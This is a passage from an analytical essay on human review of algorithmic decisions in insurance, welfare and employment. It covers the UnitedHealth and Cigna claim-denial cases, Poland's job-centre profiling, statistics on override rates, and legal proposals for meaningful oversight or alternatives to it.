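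Patients and their families brought a class action against UnitedHealth in 2023. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let them argue that the company had broken its contracts, which promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The *Order* (2026) issued by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota on 9 March cites a Senate investigation that found the company's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using NaviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The software, the company's policies or both could explain that increase.

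In August 2026 the court had not yet decided whether the doctors' review was real. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that the two sides were still disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence about premiums. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

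### Cigna's signatures

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. At Cigna, another large insurer, doctors met this requirement by signing denials in batches, according to former employees and internal records examined by the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Cigna's PxDx system checks claims against a list of the tests and procedures that the company accepts for each diagnosis. If a claim doesn't match, the software marks it for denial and a doctor signs.

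Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The review was less individual than that average suggests, because the doctors did not open the files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Each month the company sent its doctors a scorecard showing how many cases they had handled.

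Careful review would have defeated the system's purpose. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed it, explained that it had been cheaper for Cigna to pay small claims than to review them. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way cost up to a few hundred dollars. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about 2.4 million dollars. It added the test. The expected saving was about 135 dollars per claim, so a proper review of each one could easily have cost more than it saved.

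Cigna also expected only 5 per cent of people to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay 350 dollars for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer sided with him seven months after the test.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to "accelerate payment of claims for certain routine screenings", and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. The company also said these reviews take place after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Muney defended the system but agreed with its critics that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. In his view, Cigna was refusing only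 what it had a right to refuse, and patients could appeal.

He may be right about many of the claims, since a denial can follow the policy even if nobody read it. But the signature does not protect a patient whose case the list did not account for. The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reports that Cigna members have sued the company in California over the system.

### Poland's unemployed

Review can also become a formality without anyone profiting from it. In 2014 Polish job centres, which had too little money to help everyone, began using software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas, a clerk entered data such as age, gender and disability, then interviewed the person and matched each answer to a fixed list. The question of what most prevented the person from returning to work, for example, had 22 permitted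 answers. The software calculated a profile from 24 items in all.

The profile determined what help she could apply for. Most of the money went to the second profile, which covered about two-thirds of people. About a third were put in the third profile, often because of illness, disability or addiction, and in practice job centres offered them little. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska add in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that people had no right to appeal against their profile.

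The clerk was therefore their main protection, since he could refuse the software's result. Early statistics indicated that clerks did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most lacked the time to consider a result in detail, and they feared trouble from supervisors if somebody later questioned their decision. According to the research institute HIIG, the rules also made it difficult to change a person's category. The labour ministry had wanted clerks to have the final say, but it also wanted job centres to decide more uniformly, and changing a profile worked against that aim.

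In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) found that policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology all shaped how well frontline staff could oversee the same system. This fits Niklas's observation that practice varied between job centres. In many, the computer's result effectively settled the decision, while staff in others treated it as one part of a broader assessment. Some clerks adjusted decisions to suit the unemployed person. Clerks also chose the answers entered into the software, so one who wanted a particular result might have obtained it by choosing different answers, and the statistics would have shown no override.

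### What a low override rate can mean

A rate of one override in 100 looks damning, but it could also mean that the software is right 99 times in 100. Let *e* be the share of results that are wrong before review, *c* the share of those that reviewers correct, and *w* the share of right results that they change by mistake. Then:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *w*

Three invented offices, each with 10,000 cases and 100 overrides, show how little the rate reveals.

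| | Wrong before review | Wrong results corrected | Right results spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, excellent reviewers | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor software, nominal review | 2,000 | 100 | 0 | 1,900 |
| Good software, random overrides | 100 | 1 | 99 | 198 |

The override rate becomes useful once somebody has independently measured the error rate, *e*, because reviewers cannot have corrected more errors than the number of results they changed. If 20 per cent of results were wrong and reviewers changed 1 per cent, they corrected at most one error in 20.

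To measure *e*, an office could give a random sample of cases to people who have not seen the software's answer and have time to contact the person concerned. It could also check records of which files reviewers opened and for how long, compare overrides before and during a known fault like the one in Allegheny County, and look at what happened to the careers of staff who overrode the software often.

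If former employees are interpreting the PxDx records correctly, the time spent on each claim was too short for anyone to have reviewed it, although some of the denials may have been correct. At NaviHealth, close agreement with the predictions is weak evidence that they were accurate, because managers had asked for that agreement. The predictions may also help cause the outcomes they predict. If an insurer stops paying on day 17 and the patient leaves because she cannot afford to stay, her record shows a 17-day stay. The physician Ziad Obermeyer told STAT that an algorithm trained on such records learns who could pay as well as who had recovered.

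*Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that Poland's profiling software relied on unreliable data and misapplied a psychometric model, and that its designers had fitted the formula to their own assumptions instead of to the results of analysis. The national audit office found that the software could lead to discrimination, with single mothers, disabled people and rural residents more likely to be put in the third profile. In a government evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work. It is hard to believe that their clerks accepted 99 per cent of the results because they thought them right. But nobody can calculate exactly how many profiles were wrong, because a profile was partly a decision about who deserved scarce help.

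Green notes that guidance from the Article 29 Working Party and the ICO treats very frequent agreement with the system as a sign that a decision is really automated. Regulators sometimes draw this conclusion too quickly. An office worried about this could tell its reviewers to disagree more often and end up like the third office in the table.

### Who takes the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the organisation behind it, at the expense of the person closest to the failure.

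Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested an innocent Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief also blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated properly, but the chief and the vendors had given them such an unreliable tool.

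The Detroit officers got into trouble for following the software, while the Polish clerks feared trouble for overriding it. A reviewer can face both risks, but the second is more pressing, because his supervisor may ask about an override this week, while a public scandal over a wrong result may never come. The prospect of blame after a scandal is therefore unlikely to make him more careful, and if one does come, his employer can say that he was free to disagree.

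This arrangement does little for the people analysed. When NaviHealth was about to end a patient's coverage, families screamed at Amber Lynch, who told them that she was only the messenger and that a doctor would decide. Van Terheyden's denial letter had a doctor's name on it, but the doctor had signed about 60,000 denials in one month and was unlikely to remember his case.

### Does requiring a reviewer make things worse?

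Green thinks review often becomes a formality. Of the 41 policies he examined, 20 restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. His first criticism, that people cannot do the oversight these policies expect, applies to all of them. An agency can satisfy the first group with a token reviewer. The second group relies on officials overriding the software, which in most studies makes results worse. The third adds explanations and warnings against over-reliance, but explanations tend to increase people's trust in wrong answers, and over-reliance persists even after training.

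These findings reflect a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified in 1983. Organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than people, then ask the same people to judge the machine's work, which is harder than doing the task. Judging the work is easier if the caseworker can phone the claimant.

His second criticism is that the promise of human review legitimises bad software. Officials and the public worry less about a flawed system if they believe somebody is checking it, and agency leaders can pass responsibility to that person. An agency can also promote its software as accurate while playing down its influence on decisions. Austria's employment service praised its profiling software as objective and precise, but told critics it was only a second opinion. Green finds a similar contradiction in the Loomis judgment, where the court hoped risk scores would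 improve sentencing, which they cannot do if they never change a sentence.

A survey of policies cannot show that agencies would have rejected the software without the reassurance of human review. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, let software accuse people of fraud with no human reviewer. Green recommends that agencies justify a system publicly before they adopt it, rather than simply removing the human reviewers. If a legislature only repealed its human review requirement, people could be subject to the same software with no person to contact.

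### Someone to hold to account

A required reviewer also gives courts something to examine. The patients suing UnitedHealth still have a case because the company's contracts promised that people would make the decisions. Without that promise, this claim would have failed along with the others.

The promise also helps the plaintiffs obtain evidence. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations about care, and to name the members of its internal AI review board. The court also found that naming only the medical directors who reviewed the named plaintiffs' cases was not enough. But it refused to make the company disclose nH Predict's source code, data and rules. The plaintiffs may therefore learn more about the reviewers than about the software.

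The average of 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on each claim matters for the same reason. It would be unremarkable if the law let software refuse claims alone. Maryland law calls for an insurer's doctors to be objective and flexible, so the state's insurance regulator could tell ProPublica that doctors who merely rubber-stamped the software's decisions would have difficulty complying. The Amsterdam court could likewise ask what Uber's specialists knew and did.

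In these cases, the organisation has to answer, and the reviewer is useful mainly as a witness. That largely meets Elish's concern but meets Green's less well, because a court can expose a nominal review only after it has failed people, and usually long after. A hospital executive told STAT that in disputes similar to the UnitedHealth case, "the appeal outlasts the beneficiary". If the UnitedHealth case keeps to its schedule, it will be ready for trial four years after it began, and three of the named plaintiffs are already the estates of people who have died.

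Campaigners, auditors and courts can also hold a system to account, without relying on a named human reviewer. In Poland, unemployed people could not challenge their profiles, and the clerks who confirmed those profiles played no part in ending the system. Campaigners went to court to obtain the scoring rules, auditors criticised the results, and in 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the software could use. The government then moved to abolish the system by December 2019.

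If the claimant in the benefits office sued, she would want the caseworker to testify about how many files he had that day, what target he worked under and what happened to colleagues who cleared more people. If the court asked only whether he had been careless, the office could dismiss him, and the next claimant's caseworker would still have 70 files to review.

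## What would make review protect people, and what could replace it?

To improve the next claimant's chances, the office would have to change the caseworker's job. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of review to be reducing risk, and argue that a reviewer is effective if and only if he meets four conditions. The EDPS later built on their analysis. The first column of the table shortens the paper's definitions of these conditions, and the other two apply them to the benefits office.

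| Condition | In the benefits office | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power: he can make a relevant change | Clearing a flag keeps the claimant's payments going | Whether the people he cleared last month got their money on time |
| Epistemic access: he knows enough about the situation | He can learn facts the software lacked, such as a loan | How many files in a random sample contain anything the claimant said or sent |
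| Self-control: he can choose an action and carry it out | He is alert enough to study a file and act on what he finds | Whether he clears fewer flags late in his shift, if files arrive in random order |
| Fitting intentions: he wants to do what the role requires | He tries to spare honest people as well as catch fraudsters | What his targets and his annual appraisal reward |

Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. The caseworker's ability to clear a flag on his screen would be one if the software put the flag back overnight. This would show up in a comparison of his clearances with the payments, but not in the office's manual.

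Their examples of lost self-control mostly concern the reviewer's state of mind, such as when he is exhausted or the work is too dull for anyone to keep paying attention. The EDPS lists *agency* instead, and adds that reviewers can exercise it only if they don't fear consequences from their employer. A well-rested caseworker who has seen a colleague lose her job for clearing too many flags may have self-control but lack agency. An outsider should therefore also ask what happened to the staff who cleared the most flags.

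Reviewers' intentions are harder to inspect, but their incentives are often documented. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, which Australia's social security agency ran between 2016 and 2019. The system compared people's reported income with tax data and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but many processed them without proper review because internal targets rewarded the number of notices more than their accuracy. The EDPS thinks the staff had, in theory, the power and understanding to stop a wrong notice.

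The fourth condition doesn't specify the reviewer's role, so someone has to define it. If the office tells its caseworker that the risk to guard against is paying fraudsters, he can meet all four conditions while protecting the budget rather than the claimant. Sterz and colleagues want reviewers to consider everyone with a stake in the decision, and the EDPS expressly includes the people affected. The claimant needs the office to write that duty into the caseworker's job description.

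Sterz and colleagues say that the first three conditions together make a reviewer morally responsible for the outcome, and they summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. This could help the caseworker, because an office that blames him for a wrong flag implies that he had the power, knowledge and self-control to prevent it. That is hard to defend if the office gave him two minutes and no phone.

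They do not say how much of each condition is enough, since that depends on the setting. They also point out that the AI Act's list of what overseers must understand covers the system's output but not its input. The claimant's whole problem is that the software lacks an input. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) instead judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, including any harm that the reviewer's own interventions cause. These results are closer to what the claimant cares about, but take longer to measure.

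### Thinking before looking

A judge who sees a high risk score first tends to notice the facts that fit it. Sterz and colleagues therefore suggest showing reviewers the output only after they have made up their own minds. The EDPS says that some radiology workflows encourage doctors to work in this order, and that it can reduce automation bias. The office could also measure how often a caseworker who meant to clear someone changes his mind after seeing the score.

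The benefits office can't easily copy the radiologists, though. The caseworker receives only flagged files, so he knows the software has flagged a file before he opens it. To hide which files were flagged, the office would have to mix in unflagged ones. If half his files were unflagged, he would have twice as many to read, and he would be reading the bank statements of people nobody had suspected.

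The office could instead make him pause. Sterz and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in which forcing people to think about a case for themselves seemed to somewhat reduce the influence of the system's answer. People also accepted the system less, which may tempt a manager to switch the feature off. The EDPS recommends "awareness checkpoints", short questions or simulated problems that interrupt the routine, but gives no figures for how many errors they prevent.

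A reviewer who has to write a report whenever he overrides the software may let a wrong flag stand to avoid the work, as Sterz and colleagues point out. The office would do better to ask him, whenever he confirms a flag, which innocent explanation he considered and how he ruled it out. He may eventually paste in the same answer every time, but an auditor could at least see that.

### Planting errors

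The EDPS recommends Threat Image Projection, a technique used in luggage screening, as a way to keep reviewers attentive when real errors are rare. Software inserts a fictional threat into the X-ray image at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether they caught it. The EDPS doesn't report how much detection improves. A 2008 study by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey offers some related evidence. Both the EDPS and Sterz and colleagues cite it as showing that people who experience a system's failures in training rely on it less blindly afterwards.

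A benefits office that tests its caseworkers with invented files would need to include innocent claimants. If it planted only fraudulent claims, as airports plant only threats when they test screeners, it would train its caseworkers to be suspicious. A suitable file might describe a claimant whose deposits doubled, with a letter from her sister in the correspondence folder that explains the increase.

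Ten such files would be enough to expose a very poor reviewer. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of false flags will catch at least six of the ten about 97 per cent of the time, while one who catches 20 per cent will do so less than 1 per cent of the time. It would take many more files to distinguish a reviewer who catches 80 per cent from one who catches 65 per cent, and each file takes time that a real claimant needs.

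The caseworker also can't phone the invented claimant unless a colleague agrees to play her. Without that, the test measures only how well he reads a file. He might pass every time and still miss real loans, because in most real cases the sister hasn't already written to the benefits office about the loan.

### More time and a second reader

The EDPS wants organisations to give reviewers enough time, because time pressure can worsen automation bias, but it doesn't say how many minutes to allow. A caseworker who spent 30 minutes on each flagged person, enough for a phone call, would finish 14 files in a seven-hour day instead of 70, so the office would need five times as many caseworkers. It may decide it is cheaper to buy software that flags fewer innocent people, which should also be better for claimants.

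Another way to save time is to send the reviewer only the doubtful cases. Sterz and colleagues describe *conformal prediction*, in which the software proposes a set of possible answers instead of one. The method guarantees that the set contains the right answer with at least a chosen probability, say 95 per cent. If the set has one member, the system uses that answer without human review. If it has several, a human chooses among them. On certain tasks, people who had to choose from the set were more accurate.

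The guarantee is an average over many cases, so it may not hold for an unusual one. It also depends on the right answer being among the labels the software can use. If the software can label a deposit only as wages, a pension or gambling winnings, no set will include "loan from sister", and a caseworker who must choose from the set can't add it.

Two caseworkers could also check each file, and the EDPS suggests that they work in parallel so that neither knows the other's answer. Suppose each clears 60 per cent of false flags, and the office drops a flag if either clears it. If their mistakes were independent, together they would clear 84 per cent (1 − 0.4²). But both read the same bank statements, so they will tend to miss the same loans. If the second caseworker repeats every mistake the first makes, the office pays for two checks and still clears 60 per cent.

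### Audits and telephone calls

An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS says this raises questions about how independent their judgement was. The rate at which police follow or override recommendations can't show how many of those recommendations were wrong.

To protect the claimant, auditors would have to recheck confirmed flags district by district, because a pattern like the one among Kentucky's bail judges doesn't show in any single file. The EDPS wants audit results to lead to changes in the software and the training. It also acknowledges that sampling happens after the harm, and that mistakes in cases outside the sample may never be corrected.

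Among the cases discussed so far, Michigan provides the best evidence for telephoning the claimant, since some of the reversals there followed contact with the people accused. But this was a review of old cases, not an experiment, so it can't show how many wrong findings a call beforehand would have prevented. The EDPS recommends feedback forms, clear appeals and anonymous reporting, and wants organisations to tell people what changed as a result, but most of this happens after the decision.

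A call from a fraud office can be frightening, and a nervous person may forget to mention the loan. The office could let her choose to answer in writing, or with an adviser present.

### Eight tutors and a chatbot

Most experiments on reviewers last about an hour, but a caseworker does the job for years. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that satisfying work could make reviewers more likely to have fitting intentions, though it won't change someone who means harm. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months to see how oversight work feels over time.

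The course gave 159 students an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the assistant had behaved. The researchers sat in on weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires. By the first workshop, after six weeks, the tutors found the work repetitive, and one described it as "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They couldn't tell whether their comments made any difference.

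In week nine the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them, share them with one another, receive comments on their feedback and send messages to students. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier comments to rewrite the assistant's instructions once, so that it gave shorter explanations and less revealing hints.

The tutors liked the filter and the sharing feature best. Between the two workshops, ratings of mastery, roughly how competent and well informed they felt, rose for all but one tutor, whose rating stayed the same. But they still doubted that their comments mattered. Although they praised the sharing feature, all but one rated their connection to other people through the work the same as before or lower. Faas and colleagues suspect that the feature made them notice how little contact they had with students.

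The study is small, the tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, and a clumsy hint in a statistics exercise does far less harm than losing an income. The study also measured the tutors' experience of the work, not how many of the assistant's errors they caught or whether any student learned more. So it can't show that a better interface protects the person analysed.

Its most useful finding for the benefits office is that the tutors gave contradictory feedback because nobody had decided how the assistant should behave. The tutors noticed this and asked for a common standard. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can display a standard and help people discuss it, but somebody in charge has to choose it. Caseworkers who disagree about whether a family loan counts as income have the same problem. They also need to hear what happened to the people they cleared, or, like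 the tutors, they will wonder whether the work is worth the effort.

### A well-calibrated machine

All this would be expensive, and some scholars think the law should demand something else. *The right to human decision* distinguishes three rights that people propose under that name: to appeal a machine's decision to a human, to opt out of a machine's decision in advance, and to keep machines out of certain decisions.

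Huq considers four justifications for a right to a human decision: accuracy across the whole population, people's interest in taking part, the state's duty to give reasoned and individual decisions, and the burdens that machine decisions may place on others. He concludes that none supports a general right, so he prefers a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

His proposal mainly serves justice. Its great strength is that engineers can test the software on 10,000 old files and correct a mistake for everyone, including people who would never have appealed.

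Huq uses "well-calibrated" broadly, for a system that is soundly built. In the narrower statistical sense, a score is calibrated if it matches how often the predicted event happens. Of 100 people given a 40 per cent risk of fraud, about 40 should have committed it. Suppose the software gives everyone in two districts a score of either 40 or 2 per cent, and the office flags those with 40.

| | Claimant's district | Other district |
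|---|---|---|
| People scored at 40% | 200, of whom 80 are fraudsters | 50, of whom 20 are fraudsters |
| People scored at 2% | 800, of whom 16 are fraudsters | 950, of whom 19 are fraudsters |
| Honest people the office flags | 120 of 904 (13%) | 30 of 961 (3%) |

The scores are perfectly calibrated in both districts, but an honest person in the claimant's district is more than four times as likely to be flagged, because fraud is more common there and the software can't distinguish her from her neighbours. Calibration also doesn't determine what the office should do with a score, even though the scores accurately reflect that 60 of every 100 people flagged are honest.

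The table is valid only if somebody knows who the fraudsters are. If the office counts everyone whose flag a hasty caseworker confirmed, some of the 80 "fraudsters" are honest people whose relatives help them out. The software would then be calibrated to the office's past decisions, including its mistakes, rather than to actual fraud.

Defenders of human judgement can add that even a good score is about people like her, and that she is owed an answer about herself. They may also want a person to take moral responsibility for accusing her. Huq's right could still help her by making a false accusation less likely in the first place.

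### A better decision, whoever makes it

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese defends a right to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. This right again serves justice. Suppose caseworkers alone would wrongly stop the payments of 300 honest people a year, and software alone would do this to 100. Under a right to a human decision, 200 more honest people would lose their payments each year. A claimant who fears a prejudiced official might even want a right to have software decide.

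Lobel takes a similar view and wants a rational legal approach to deciding when to take humans out of the loop. The subtitle of Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), "Increasing Uptake, but Decreasing Accuracy", suggests that keeping a human for reassurance makes decisions less accurate. The combined experiments of Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest that including a human reduces accuracy on tasks at which AI beats people.

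Whether software is better than a caseworker depends on how the office weighs ruining a claimant against missing a fraudster. The comparison also has to be fair. Software that outperforms a caseworker with 70 files may do worse than one with 14 files and a telephone, and the office has an interest in testing it only against the first.

For accusations and punishments, defenders of human judgement would say that a correct result is only part of a good decision. Someone who shares Coglianese's view could accept this and say that respect, a hearing and a clear explanation also make a decision better. But then the right no longer settles whether the person accused or punished gets a human, because people will disagree about how many errors to accept in exchange for a hearing.

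### Approval before use

Green proposes that before an agency buys a system, it must justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that any human oversight it promises works. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could adopt the system only with democratic approval.

This serves transparency and a collective form of autonomy, since people who might become claimants get a say in the rules. It puts the work on the institution, which has the records, and it can stop a bad system before anyone misses a rent payment. The benefits office would have to show that a caseworker with 70 files a day can catch false flags, which it couldn't do. Someone at the hearing might also ask how the system treats family loans.

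The EDPS also supports public evaluation and approval before use, and thinks some systems, such as emotion recognition in recruitment, should be rejected. It describes a related proposal by the scholar Johann Laux, *institutionalised distrust*, which assumes that reviewers may be biased or make mistakes. Laux would have organisations publish a justification for the system and the results of tests on their reviewers, and rotate supervisors.

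A majority may approve a harsh system if it applies mostly to people on benefits. Their approval may also become outdated, because the office may retrain the software a year later. People at a public meeting cannot foresee every honest explanation, so defenders of human judgement will still want someone who can accept a new one. Green's proposal allows for such a person, but the agency would have to prove that the person is useful, for example by planting test files or rechecking confirmed flags.

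### Before, after and above the loop

In *Should we ban automated decisions?* (2025), the Oxford law professor Adams-Prassl doubts that one rule can suit consumer loans, hospitals and dismissals. He would replace the broad ban in Article 22 with narrower bans and with human involvement at other points. People would help to shape a system (before the loop), challenge its decisions (after the loop) and regularly review its overall effects (above the loop). Adams-Prassl's *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026) is harsher, concluding that the right "has failed on all counts" when judged against its aims, from accuracy to dignity, and that the law should foster human agency through these other kinds of involvement.

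He and four colleagues worked out the details for employment in 2023, in *Regulating algorithmic management*. They would require meaningful human involvement only in dismissals, partly because dismissal is so harmful and partly because reviewers who must approve every decision tend to approve whatever they are given. (The EU's Platform Work Directive now requires a human to decide whether to restrict, suspend or close a platform worker's account.) Under their proposal, workers could get written reasons for any decision that software takes *or supports*, discuss the facts with a competent person, and have the decision reviewed and corrected.

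The words "or supports" would close the gap in Article 22. The claimant could demand an explanation and a hearing even if a qualified caseworker had confirmed her flag, so the office would gain nothing by adding a token reviewer.

The blueprint would also require employers to consult workers' representatives before introducing a system, and would let those representatives obtain data about many workers, with the workers' consent. Adams-Prassl and his colleagues argue that systematic errors become visible only in aggregate data, which is why the claimant has difficulty discovering how the office treats her district. Of the four proposals, this one does the most for autonomy, and it also serves transparency.

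"Failed on all counts" is too strong. Hotline workers in Allegheny County did catch some of the tool's errors, and drivers in Amsterdam won because Uber couldn't show that its reviewers had done their job. A defender of human judgement could say that nominal review has failed, and that few institutions have paid for substantive review. The proposed hearing after the loop also needs a reviewer, who will need time, information and the power to change the result just as much as the caseworker does.

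The rest would be harder for claimants to use than for employees. Many workers have a union or a works council to consult, but a benefits office seldom has to consult anyone on claimants' behalf before it chooses its warning signs. In South Africa, a think tank and a campaign took on that role for grant applicants, but they had to do it in court, after the government had made the rules.
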